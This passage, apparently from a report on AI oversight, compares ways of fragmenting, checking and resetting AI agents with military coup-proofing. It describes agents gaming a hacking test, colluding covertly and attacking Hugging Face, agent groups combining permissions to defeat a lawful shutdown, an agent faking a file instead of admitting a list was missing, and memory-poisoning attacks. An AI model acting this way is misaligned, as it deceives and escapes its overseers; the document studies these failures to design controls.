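Besides appointing an instance that can block payments, the pump company could split up the purchasing tasks or the permissions, or stop the instances from communicating. The table compares these measures with what a counterweight to an army needs: its own command, interests that differ from the army's, and the ability to act in time.

| Measure | At the pump company | Its own command? | Different interests? | Able to act in time? |
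|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting tasks | One instance compares prices, another writes orders, a third chases deliveries | No, if one manager directs them all | No | No, unless one can halt another's work |
| Splitting permissions | One instance approves orders and another pays | Yes, if neither can change the other's permissions | Not by itself | Yes, because no payment goes out without approval |
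| Isolating communication | The instances cannot write to one another | No | No | No, because it makes coordination harder but stops nothing |
| Appointing a checker | One instance reads every order and can block the payment | Yes, if it answers to the finance director | Only if its model, instructions or information differ | Yes, if payments wait for it |

Of the ways to fragment work, splitting tasks does the least to create a counterweight. If three instances share the payment credential, each can pay anyone, however narrow its job is. Splitting tasks does slow the accumulation of power, because each instance deals with fewer suppliers and learns less about them. Isolation works by making a plot hard to coordinate, while split permissions and checkers work by making it easier to resist a plot, and resistance mattered more in De Bruin's cases.

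The condition about interests is the hardest to apply to software. Unlike a guard officer, an AI instance has no pay or rank to lose. The nearest equivalent to a rival interest is a difference in training, instructions or information.

### Permissions that combine

The pump company might let one instance add suppliers to its approved list, another mark orders as urgent, and a third pay for urgent orders from approved suppliers without asking the director. Each permission looks harmless, but together they could allow the instances to send the company's money to a stranger within minutes. This could happen without any plot if each instance made one careless decision.

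*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) models five AI agents that run parts of a military computing system. The government has lawfully ordered one program to stop, and the paper examines which groups of agents could restart it using only their ordinary permissions. From a clean start, no agent can restart it alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can (counting each agent alone as a group), and the smallest of these has two members.

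The result follows from how the permissions work. In the model, the rule for using a permission depends on the state of the system, such as whether a supplier is on the approved list, and not on who is asking. If *P₁* is the first agent's set of permissions, *P₂* the second's and so on, then:

what a group can do = what one agent could do with *P₁* ∪ *P₂* ∪ …

Dividing permissions among instances therefore requires more than one of them to act, but does not reduce what they can do together. It can also mislead a company that reviews each instance separately, because every review may find nothing wrong. The same problem arises with the model's four emergency powers, because a different office approves each one. None is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 ways of granting some, all or none of them would let the agents defeat the stop.

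Sahoo and Shenk point to a remedy that only a divided system can use. A rule can require that the agent requesting an action is not the agent that created the conditions for it. Under such a rule, an instance at the pump company that had added a supplier to the approved list could not then request a payment to that supplier. The equation above no longer holds, because the outcome now depends on which instance makes the request. A single instance with both permissions would need a second instance to complete the payment.

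Under the rule, misuse requires more instances, but as Sahoo and Shenk note, the rule does not make the system safe by itself. Two instances can still do together what one cannot. The company's software must also be able to tell the instances apart, because one that has obtained another's credential can request the payment under the other's name.

Old decisions weaken the protection further, because in the model a single agent can defeat the stop if certain decisions from an earlier episode are still in force. At the pump company, leftover authority such as the deposit permission from the spring could also let one agent act without an accomplice. The only restriction that worked from every starting point in the basic model was on restarting programs, which every successful group had to do as its final step. The equivalent for purchasing would be a strict check on the payment itself, regardless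 of earlier approvals.

Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand, without code or an experiment. Their agents follow fixed rules, which do not come from a working system, and neither learn nor plan. The analysis proves that separate reviews can miss a dangerous combination, but it does not show how often real agents would find or use one. To measure that, Sahoo and Shenk propose comparing one AI agent that has all the permissions with several agents that divide the same permissions, with equal budgets and information.

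A company can't review every combination of instances, because twenty instances can form more than a million groups. A simpler precaution is to ask what one instance could do with all the permissions at once, and to assume that any instances likely to act alike could do the same together.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Isolating instances should stop them from combining their permissions, but isolation failed on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat.

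METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate through software they all used. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

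The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon had names, mailboxes and rules for pausing shared work, and later some signed their messages to prove who had written them. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. METR judged that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of what the group did.

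Leaders also emerged. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it detailed notes and handed over its work, and the successor took a name modelled on the founder's. While the successor was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents later took the lead in coordinating the attack.

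These agents were cooperating within hours, although they had never been in contact before and a lack of contact hampers plotters in rival forces. Their similarity probably helped. About 95 per cent were instances of a single research model, and the rest appear to have been instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to understand without more context, and suggests that they may already have had this context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

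The agents put up little resistance. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond what they were supposed to do, and METR describes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. But to act as a counterweight, an agent would have to try to stop the attack, as a presidential guard would have to leave its barracks to stop a coup.

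Activity on the board fell after about 01:30 on July 12, when many agents' runs ended at once. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Because so many other agents stopped at the same time, the effect of removing the leaders can't be separated from the effect of having fewer agents. METR also attributes the decline partly to a lack of useful results, since the attack had revealed little about how to trick the scoring. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, at least one other agent was acting as an important coordinator.

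METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This model shared weights with some of the agents it was studying. The investigators found errors in its work and thought it too readily adopted the agents' point of view. They did not catch it lying, but couldn't rule that out.

Companies can close the channel that these agents used and still leave others open. In one experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent had to arrange an urgent clinic appointment for a different patient. With four of the five models tested, agents that could not message one another did at least as well as agents that could, probably because they could still leave notes in shared patient records. At the pump company, agents could likewise exchange messages through a comments field in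 a shared order book.

Instances may also act together without any way to communicate. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave agents a forecast of what other drivers would do. Agents running on the same model tended to react to it the same way, even when their past experience of the roads differed. Three isolated purchasing instances that read the same false rumour of a shortage might likewise all decide to pay large deposits.

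### Checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose the purchasing instance and a checker would each wrongly accept one invoice in ten when working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one invoice in a hundred gets past both. If the checker wrongly accepts half of the invoices that the purchasing instance wrongly accepts, five in a hundred get past both, and the checker is far less useful than one would expect from its own error rate.

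Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so chance would have produced 33 per cent. Among 349 models tested on questions with more answer choices, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

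Using a checker from another developer helps only modestly. Among the 71 models, a pair from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than a comparable pair from different companies. In the larger set the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern has continued, the best current models may share even more.

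Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

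Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. The judge accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. A judge was most likely to be too generous in the kind of arrangement the pump company might naturally choose, with a cheap model running purchasing and the same developer's best model checking the orders.

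Agents from different companies can still mislead one another when they trust the same records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. It comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. A Claude model asked to look up the list created an empty file with a suitable name instead of saying that the list was missing. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

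All this evidence is about models' mistakes rather than their motives. Two models that choose the same wrong answer to a history question might still differ in whether they would help another agent hide a payment. The OpenAI incident is more relevant to motives, but nearly all the agents in it ran on one model, so it can't show whether a different model would have resisted.

### When each instance leaves the problem to another

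A checker can also fail because it does not treat a problem as its responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks, using five Claude models. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times with each model.

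In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The share of cases it caught therefore showed how much weight the agents had given to safety. The other task involved a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

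| Model | Sepsis: team's safety score compared with a single agent's | News: team's safety score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

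A company could not have predicted these gaps by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on the other task. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than the team. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

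Peer review did not reliably help. The researchers gave each coder a reviewer, had the coders review one another, or had the manager review everything. Reviewers could always send work back, and in some versions their instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the single agent's level of safety. On the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

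The safety lead ran on the same model as the agents it was correcting, so a checker with shared weights can still be useful when the problem is neglect rather than shared bad judgement. But a safety lead that can change everything is hard to reconcile with fragmentation. At the pump company, the safety lead would be a single instance controlling every step of purchasing, which the company was trying to avoid.

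A lead that could read everything and block any payment, but change nothing, would be safer. The manager's reviews were the closest thing to this in the experiment, and they were unreliable. Review may work better for payments, however, because blocking a bad payment is often enough, whereas a faulty program has to be repaired.

The lead's place in the chain of command may matter too. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. They appointed an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, which had the clearest gap on this task, teams with such a lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. This experiment comes closest to testing a counterweight with its own command.

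In those teams, every agent worked towards the same goal. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave each agent a different user to serve. They compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users, across 77 scenarios in four settings and with up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. The teams did worse overall. As they grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5, an average of fewer than two active agents in a team of 16, and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

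The same experiment gives some reason for optimism about instances that share weights, because instances of one model did work against each other when they served different users. In teams of GPT or Qwen models, agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Different instructions can thus create something like rival interests between copies. But these agents were competing for a budget, which doesn't prove that they would stop one another from misusing it.

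A fixed rule in the software sometimes works better than putting an agent in charge. In another setting, agents placed a group food order or made a group booking, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Agents often committed to the order before reading the message about the request. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, the final order met the request in 46 per cent of cases with no change to the setup, and in 47 per cent when only a lead agent could place the order. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73 per cent.

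### What would make instances independent

Sahoo and Shenk count a means of control as independent only if the agents it controls can't alter, suppress, impersonate or revoke any part of it, and if it keeps working when they fail. An instance with the title of auditor would not meet this standard if it used the same login system as the purchasing instance and the purchasing instance could reset its password. At the pump company, the finance director should issue the checker's credentials and instructions, and nobody in purchasing, human or AI, should be able to change them.

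The checker also needs its own information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to choose between services with limited capacity. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each member received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the experiment used the same set of numbers overall. The result suggests that different inputs can make instances of one model behave less alike. Random numbers would not help check an invoice, but the checker could receive the invoice directly from the foundry and the delivery record from the warehouse, instead of a summary by the purchasing instance.

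Reid and colleagues recommend that agents give their first answer before seeing the others', since models tend to drift towards the group's view. They also recommend using different models, though they concede that the AI Village agents misled one another despite coming from different companies. For large payments, the company could add checks that don't rely on a language model. A short program can compare the bank details on an invoice with those on the original contract, and a person can telephone the foundry.

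The company can measure how far the checker's mistakes overlap with the purchasing instance's. Suppose it tests both on 200 fake invoices, and the purchasing instance accepts 40 while the checker accepts 30, or 15 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker should also accept about 15 per cent of the 40 that the purchasing instance accepted, which is 6. If it accepts 20 of them, the two tend to make the same mistakes, and the company should change the checker's model or the information it receives.

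That test would not reveal whether the checker would approve an invoice as a favour to another instance. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack at its busiest hour, and they found some wish to help peers or the group in 21 of them. The company could send the checker a second set of fake invoices, half with a plea from the purchasing instance to approve them and half with the same plea from a human buyer. If the checker approves more invoices for the instance than for the human, the company should count the two instances as one agent when it reviews their permissions.

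## Resetting AI agents: what is erased and what survives

Fragmentation limits what one instance can do alone, but each instance can still collect notes, passwords and contacts as long as it runs. Engineers use "reset" for everything from opening a new conversation to reinstalling a computer, so the kind of reset determines how much of this is removed.

### Kinds of reset

The first four measures in the table are resets. The other two are separate steps a company must take to limit power held outside the instance.

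| Measure | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearing the context**: ending the session and starting another | The current context | Memory files and everything outside the instance |
| **Wiping the memory**: deleting the memory files | The agent's notes | Backups, passwords saved in other files, and programs the agent wrote |
| **Restoring a snapshot**: returning the instance's files to a saved earlier state | Whatever the instance stored after the snapshot | Whatever it stored before, and everything outside the instance |
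| **Restoring the whole machine**: replacing the agent's computer, or the sealed-off container it runs in, with a clean copy | All files, programs and scheduled tasks on the machine | The weights and everything kept elsewhere |
| **Revoking credentials** | Access through every credential on the company's list, including access to money and computing accounts | Accounts the company doesn't know about |
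| **Clearing shared records** | Entries in the shared store | Copies that other agents have made |

None of these measures changes the model's weights or the habits of suppliers' sales staff. Restoring a snapshot can also undo earlier deletions. If the pump company deletes a record in July and restores a June snapshot in August, the record comes back.

Deleting a note while an agent is running doesn't remove the note's effects. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) points out that a running agent also has summaries, pending plans and a cache of the model's internal calculations on the text so far, all of which may reflect the note. People can edit single entries in a memory file, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they can hardly do the same with a model's internal states. Removing a single experience from the model's weights is harder still. A company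 that trains its model on an agent's past work therefore moves what the agent learned from the memory file, where it is easiest to erase, to the weights, where it is hardest.

The steps also need to happen together. Restoring a database does not remove faulty reasoning from an agent's context, as *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) notes. If the pump company restored the purchasing agent's files but left its session open, the agent could write its old conclusions back within minutes. Shared records cause the same problem on a larger scale. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents' messages survived resets of their containers. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, decisions left over from an earlier episode let one agent do what would otherwise take two.

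### How fast power builds up again

The calculation below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real agent. Suppose an agent gains an amount *a* of independent power between resets, and the carry-over share *p* survives each reset. Just before the first reset it holds *a*. Just before the second it holds *a* + *pa*, and just before the third *a* + *pa* + *p*²*a*. Just before the *n*th reset, the total is:

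*a*(1 − *pⁿ*)/(1 − *p*)

If *p* is below 1, *pⁿ* shrinks towards zero as the resets continue, so holdings approach the ceiling already given for the purchasing agent, *a*/(1 − *p*). The table shows how quickly this happens when *a* = 10.

| Carry-over share | Before the 1st reset | Before the 4th | Before the 12th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
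| 0.9 | 10 | 34.4 | 71.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 120 | None |

A small cut in the carry-over share lowers the ceiling most when the share is high. Cutting the share from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the ceiling, from 100 to 50, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0 lowers the ceiling only from about 11 to 10.

Power can also produce more power. A supplier may give credit to an agent that has paid promptly, and one contact may introduce another. If holdings grow at a rate *r* over an interval *T* between resets, each unit that survives one reset becomes *e^(rT)* units by the next. Total holdings then stay bounded only if:

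*p* × *e^(rT)* < 1

If holdings grow at 10 per cent a day and resets are weekly, holdings roughly double between resets (*e^(rT)* is about 2.01), so the carry-over share must be below about 0.50. With daily resets, holdings have less time to grow, so the share need only be below about 0.90.

Daily resets have this advantage only if each one removes the same share as a weekly reset would. That is unlikely when the agent's power is in several stores. Suppose half of each week's gain goes into memory files, which the reset wipes, and half into accounts on suppliers' websites, which it does not affect. The accounts add 5 every week, so just before the twelfth reset the agent holds 65, of which 60 will survive. But the first reset removes half of the agent's power, so the company might estimate a carry-over share of 0.5 and wrongly expect a ceiling of 20. It should therefore estimate the share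 for each store separately. More frequent resets have no effect on a store whose carry-over share is 1.

### Proactive recovery in computer security

Security researchers have studied a similar problem. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, considered a network in which defenders find and clean infected machines as fast as viruses infect new ones. Every machine may be infected at some point, but never more than a fixed fraction at once. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that such a network can still compute correct results if it does the work with enough redundancy.

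Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, built a working system on this principle. Several machines, called replicas, carry out the same requests. With 3*f* + 1 replicas, the system tolerates *f* faulty ones, so four replicas tolerate one. A user accepts an answer once *f* + 1 replicas agree on it, because at least one of those must be sound. The replicas take turns to recover:

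1. A timer that an intruder can't alter without physical access interrupts the replica.
2. The replica saves its data and restarts from a read-only copy of its software.
3. It changes the keys that the machines use to recognise one another's messages, so an intruder who copied the old keys can't impersonate it.
4. It compares its data with the other replicas' data and replaces any damaged parts.

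Every replica goes through this even when nothing seems wrong, because a replica under an intruder's control may behave normally until the intruder controls enough of them. The system can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within one "window of vulnerability". Castro and Liskov tested four replicas, simulating the timer and other protective hardware in software. The shortest practical window was 4 minutes for a small file store and 10.5 minutes for a larger one, so an intruder who needed an hour to break into each machine would lose the first long before gaining the second.

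A company could reset an AI agent in much the same way, with clean software, new credentials and a check of the stored notes. But proactive recovery depends on the clean copy being sound, so, like bringing in a fresh instance of the same model, it undoes a supplier's weeks of persuasion but not a tendency in the weights. An agent that tended to hoard access would start gathering it again at the same rate after each reset, and the company could lower the maximum it reached only by resetting it more often or more thoroughly.

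Proactive recovery also assumes that most replicas keep working correctly while one recovers. Castro and Liskov warn that the technique does not help if the replicas' failures are strongly correlated, and suggest running them on different operating systems, in different places and under different administrators. Because AI instances with the same weights share the same weaknesses, one fraudulent invoice could deceive most of them within a minute, long before all of them could be reset, and the majority would then confirm the wrong answer.

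Comparing the data is also difficult. Castro and Liskov's replicas are deterministic, so the same requests always produce the same results, and a mismatch reveals a fault. Two uncorrupted purchasing instances, however, might choose different foundries and write different notes about them. The pump company could still compare facts such as order totals and bank details, but a different opinion of a supplier would not be enough to show that an instance was corrupted.

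### Hourly resets on a simulated island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, reset their agents every hour for a different reason, to keep them active. The researchers gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They told it to be curious but set it no task. Thirteen copies, all running Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours alone on separate islands. The copies built towers, drew patterns with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

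Every hour, the software ended the session and returned the island's objects to their starting positions. A folder of the agent's own files survived, including a log of events and a file of techniques and beliefs. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a warning and an instruction to update these files.

Without the resets, the agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised long conversations to save space. Hourly resets helped. This evidence comes from practical experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that clearing an agent's context can make it more effective.

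The agents also kept much of what they had learned. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of them an hour to reach a set goal on a fresh island, and compared them with thirteen newcomers whose memory files were blank. Eight of the experienced agents but only two of the newcomers built more than two five-block towers. In another task, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. All 26 had the same weights, so the difference came from the files.

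Those files grew at a roughly constant rate over the 30 hours, as the calculation above predicts for a carry-over share of 1. The agents rarely deleted anything, but they had been instructed never to delete entries from the event log and warned that they would forget anything they did not save. The growth is therefore weak evidence of what agents would choose to keep without such instructions.

The five-minute warning suited this experiment but would work less well for the pump company, because an agent that is warned of a reset can choose what survives it. A company that wanted to limit its agent's power could reset the agent without notice, or have a person read its notes before the next session loads them.

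### Erasing particular memories

A full wipe would erase everything the pump company's agent has learned about foundries. Selective erasure removes particular memories and leaves the rest, and Cloos and colleagues tested it on the island. One of their agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. The twelve original cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so the agent needed this trick to build more. When the researchers erased every mention of it from the agent's files, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change. Another agent had recorded the false belief that it could not stack cubes reliably by hand. This belief had survived the resets because it was in the files, and erasing it let the agent build taller towers.

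Selective erasure was easier on the island because the memories were in plain text and the researchers knew which one they wanted to remove. Even so, an agent may rediscover what it has lost. Two of the newcomers built more than two towers, so they must have found a way within the hour to make extra cubes.

Commercial memory systems are harder to clean because a model rewrites users' messages into facts, summaries and profiles. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant a new door code. The assistant may copy the code into a fact and a daily summary, and a week later into a profile based on that summary. Deleting the user's message leaves the code in all three. They also found that mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the text of a deleted entry into a separate history table.

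In one test, an attacker with every stored file and the current encryption keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. When each item had its own key and the deleted message's key was destroyed, the attacker still recovered 67, because the secrets were also in memories with their own keys.

With Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues designed, the attacker recovered none. Linera computes the key for each memory from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory. Once the system can no longer compute the key for the original message, every memory based on it becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them first.

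The drawback is that Linera also erases harmless memories that the model wrote with the message in view. If users delete a random share *q* of their messages, a memory that the model wrote from *f* messages survives with a probability of about:

(1 − *q*)*ᶠ*

When users delete 1 per cent of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, while one based on 130 messages has a 27 per cent chance. Test results were close to these figures, with 73.0 per cent of memories erased when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. An agent that writes many small notes is therefore much easier to clean selectively than one that keeps rewriting a long summary. Linera cannot erase the secret from the weights, from other messages that repeat it, or from copies that have already left the system.

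A secret can survive the deletion of every copy if a reader can work it out from other records. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, each with a trail of evidence like this. After they deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from those messages, a model could still work out 85 to 99 per cent of the secrets from what remained. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model, left 39 to 76 per cent recoverable. Ten deletions could have been enough, since removing the right five or fewer would have broken every trail. Zhang and colleagues built the trails deliberately, so ordinary facts may be easier to erase.

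A gentler approach is to let unused memories expire. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each memory a score that falls with the time since the agent last retrieved it, and dropping the memory when its score gets too low. Under one simple setting of the formula, the score is *e*^(−*t*/30), where *t* is the number of days since the last retrieval. If the system drops memories below 0.1, a note lasts about 69 days after it was last read. This would clear out old clutter, but it is badly suited to limiting power, because the purchasing agent would keep any password it used every week and could keep others by rereading them.

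### Checking that a memory has gone

Zhang and colleagues found that checking an erasure by asking the agent can be badly misleading. In one of their systems, after the extra deletions, the assistant answered questions correctly about only 4 per cent of the secrets when it searched its own memory. The figure rose to 54 per cent when the researchers gave the same model the surviving evidence. The information was still there, and a differently worded question might have retrieved it.

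A system can also pass a simple test of forgetting by deleting too much. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, therefore checked whether a system had stored the information in the first place, whether it kept unrelated memories, whether it could still learn similar facts, and whether trick questions could extract what it had supposedly deleted. They tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget. None fully succeeded on more than 1.5 per cent, and most failed them all. The systems either kept information that simple tricks could extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

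Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose a demanding standard called verified forgetting. After a deletion, the chance that a probing question recovers the content must be below a set limit, including from raw logs, summaries, search indexes and copies passed to other agents. To meet the standard, a company needs to know where each memory came from and what the agent derived from it, but Lin and colleagues find that few published systems keep such records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback is complete only for the derived records that someone has found. A company without these records may therefore report complete success while some derived content remains.

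Searching for forbidden text is also insufficient, because it finds only content that remains readable. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes readable content from remaining influence on the agent's decisions and from material that someone could use to reconstruct the content. To detect influence on decisions, researchers can compare an agent that has its accumulated memory with a reset one, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends.

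The pump company could estimate the carry-over share with a third agent. Suppose it uses a test copy of its systems to set twenty tasks that no purchasing agent should be able to complete without fresh approval. An instance that has never been reset completes 12, a reset instance completes 7 and a brand-new one completes 2. The never-reset instance has gained the ability to complete 10 more tasks than the new one, and 5 of those 10 survived the reset, so the carry-over share is 0.5. The new instance's two successes come from permissions attached to the post, which resetting the instance will not remove.

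### Poisoned memories

Erasure is more urgent when somebody has planted the memory. A supplier might send an email claiming that the finance director has approved full payment in advance, and the purchasing agent might save this as a fact. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested it on 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. On average, the attack planted a memory that led to a harmful action in 50.3 per cent of cases. When the agents then tried to remove the planted memory, they succeeded in 86.3 per cent of the cases where it had taken hold, but kept their harmless memories in only 62.5 per cent.

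Planted memories are hard to recognise from their content, because a note such as "the director approved advance payment" looks like any other. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 planted entries, some of which the agent had reworded or mixed with genuine information. Scores range from 0 to 1, based on removing the planted information, keeping useful memories and preventing the planted information from returning. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. Combining records of each entry's source with the ability to roll back worked best. Wiping the whole memory scores zero by design because nothing useful remains. That is reasonable for repairing an agent, but a company mainly concerned about accumulated power might accept the loss.

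Deleting faulty memories doesn't always correct an agent. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem, in which an agent had to name a button in office software. Three of its memories gave the same wrong name, one as raw evidence, one as an observation and one as a ready-made answer. After one repair method deleted all three, the agent still gave that name. After a full reset it gave a different wrong name, because the reset had also removed useful context. A method that replayed the agent's earlier steps produced the right answer.

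Replaying the steps can be slow. *Forgetting Without Restarting* proves that if an agent has taken *T* steps and the unwanted information arrived at step *τ*, exact forgetting requires repeating at least *T* − *τ* + 1 steps, unless someone can trace which later words the information affected. If a false note arrived at step 40 of 100, the software restores the state from just before the note and reruns the last 61 steps without it.

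Such a replay gives the agent the state it would have had without the note, but does not change the outside world. Ding and colleagues note that methods for rolling back agents' actions usually assume that each action can be reversed or compensated for, which is not true of every payment or message.

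## What coup-proofing costs armies

Rotating, resetting or dividing AI agents could make them worse at their work as well as less powerful. Rulers have long faced the same problem with their armies. Most political scientists who study coup-proofing think it reduces military effectiveness, because the skills that win battles would also help officers seize a capital.

### Which measure causes which loss

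*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) compares how armies promote officers, train, give orders and share information. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reviews research on these practices and on purges and counterweights. The table combines the two accounts.

| Measure | How it protects the ruler | What the army loses |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion for loyalty | Commanders are less willing to rebel | Good officers, some of whom the ruler removes because they are good |
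| Rotation | Commanders have little time to win their troops' loyalty | Trust between commanders and troops |
| Restricted training | Officers can't use an exercise as cover for moving tanks into the capital | Practice, especially in large operations |
| Restricted communication | Officers have fewer chances to plot | Warnings, lessons from past battles and help from neighbouring units |
| Centralised command | No officer can move troops on his own authority | Speed and initiative |
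| Counterbalancing | Another force can resist a coup | Money and soldiers that go to the other force, and a single chain of command |
| Dismissal | Suspected plotters lose their posts | The experience of everyone who leaves |

Rotation weakens individual units. A regiment that gets a new colonel every few months may still be well equipped and train with its neighbours, but its soldiers hardly know the man giving the orders. Counterbalancing makes it harder for forces to fight side by side because they have little practice doing so, although the soldiers in each force may trust their own commanders.

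Rulers usually combine several coup-proofing measures, so it is hard to isolate the harm each one does to an army. The harm from dismissals is the easiest to measure because the empty posts can be counted. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey arrested or discharged more than 2,500 officers. *What Coup-Proofing Will Do to Turkey's Military* (Orbach 2016) reports that the air force went from 1.25 pilots per cockpit to 0.8. One analyst expected it to need at least two years to fill the vacancies.

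Quinlivan counts good training among the measures that protect rulers from coups, but Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups often restrict training, because it improves the skills a coup requires and gives officers an excuse to gather troops.

### One army with two sets of rules

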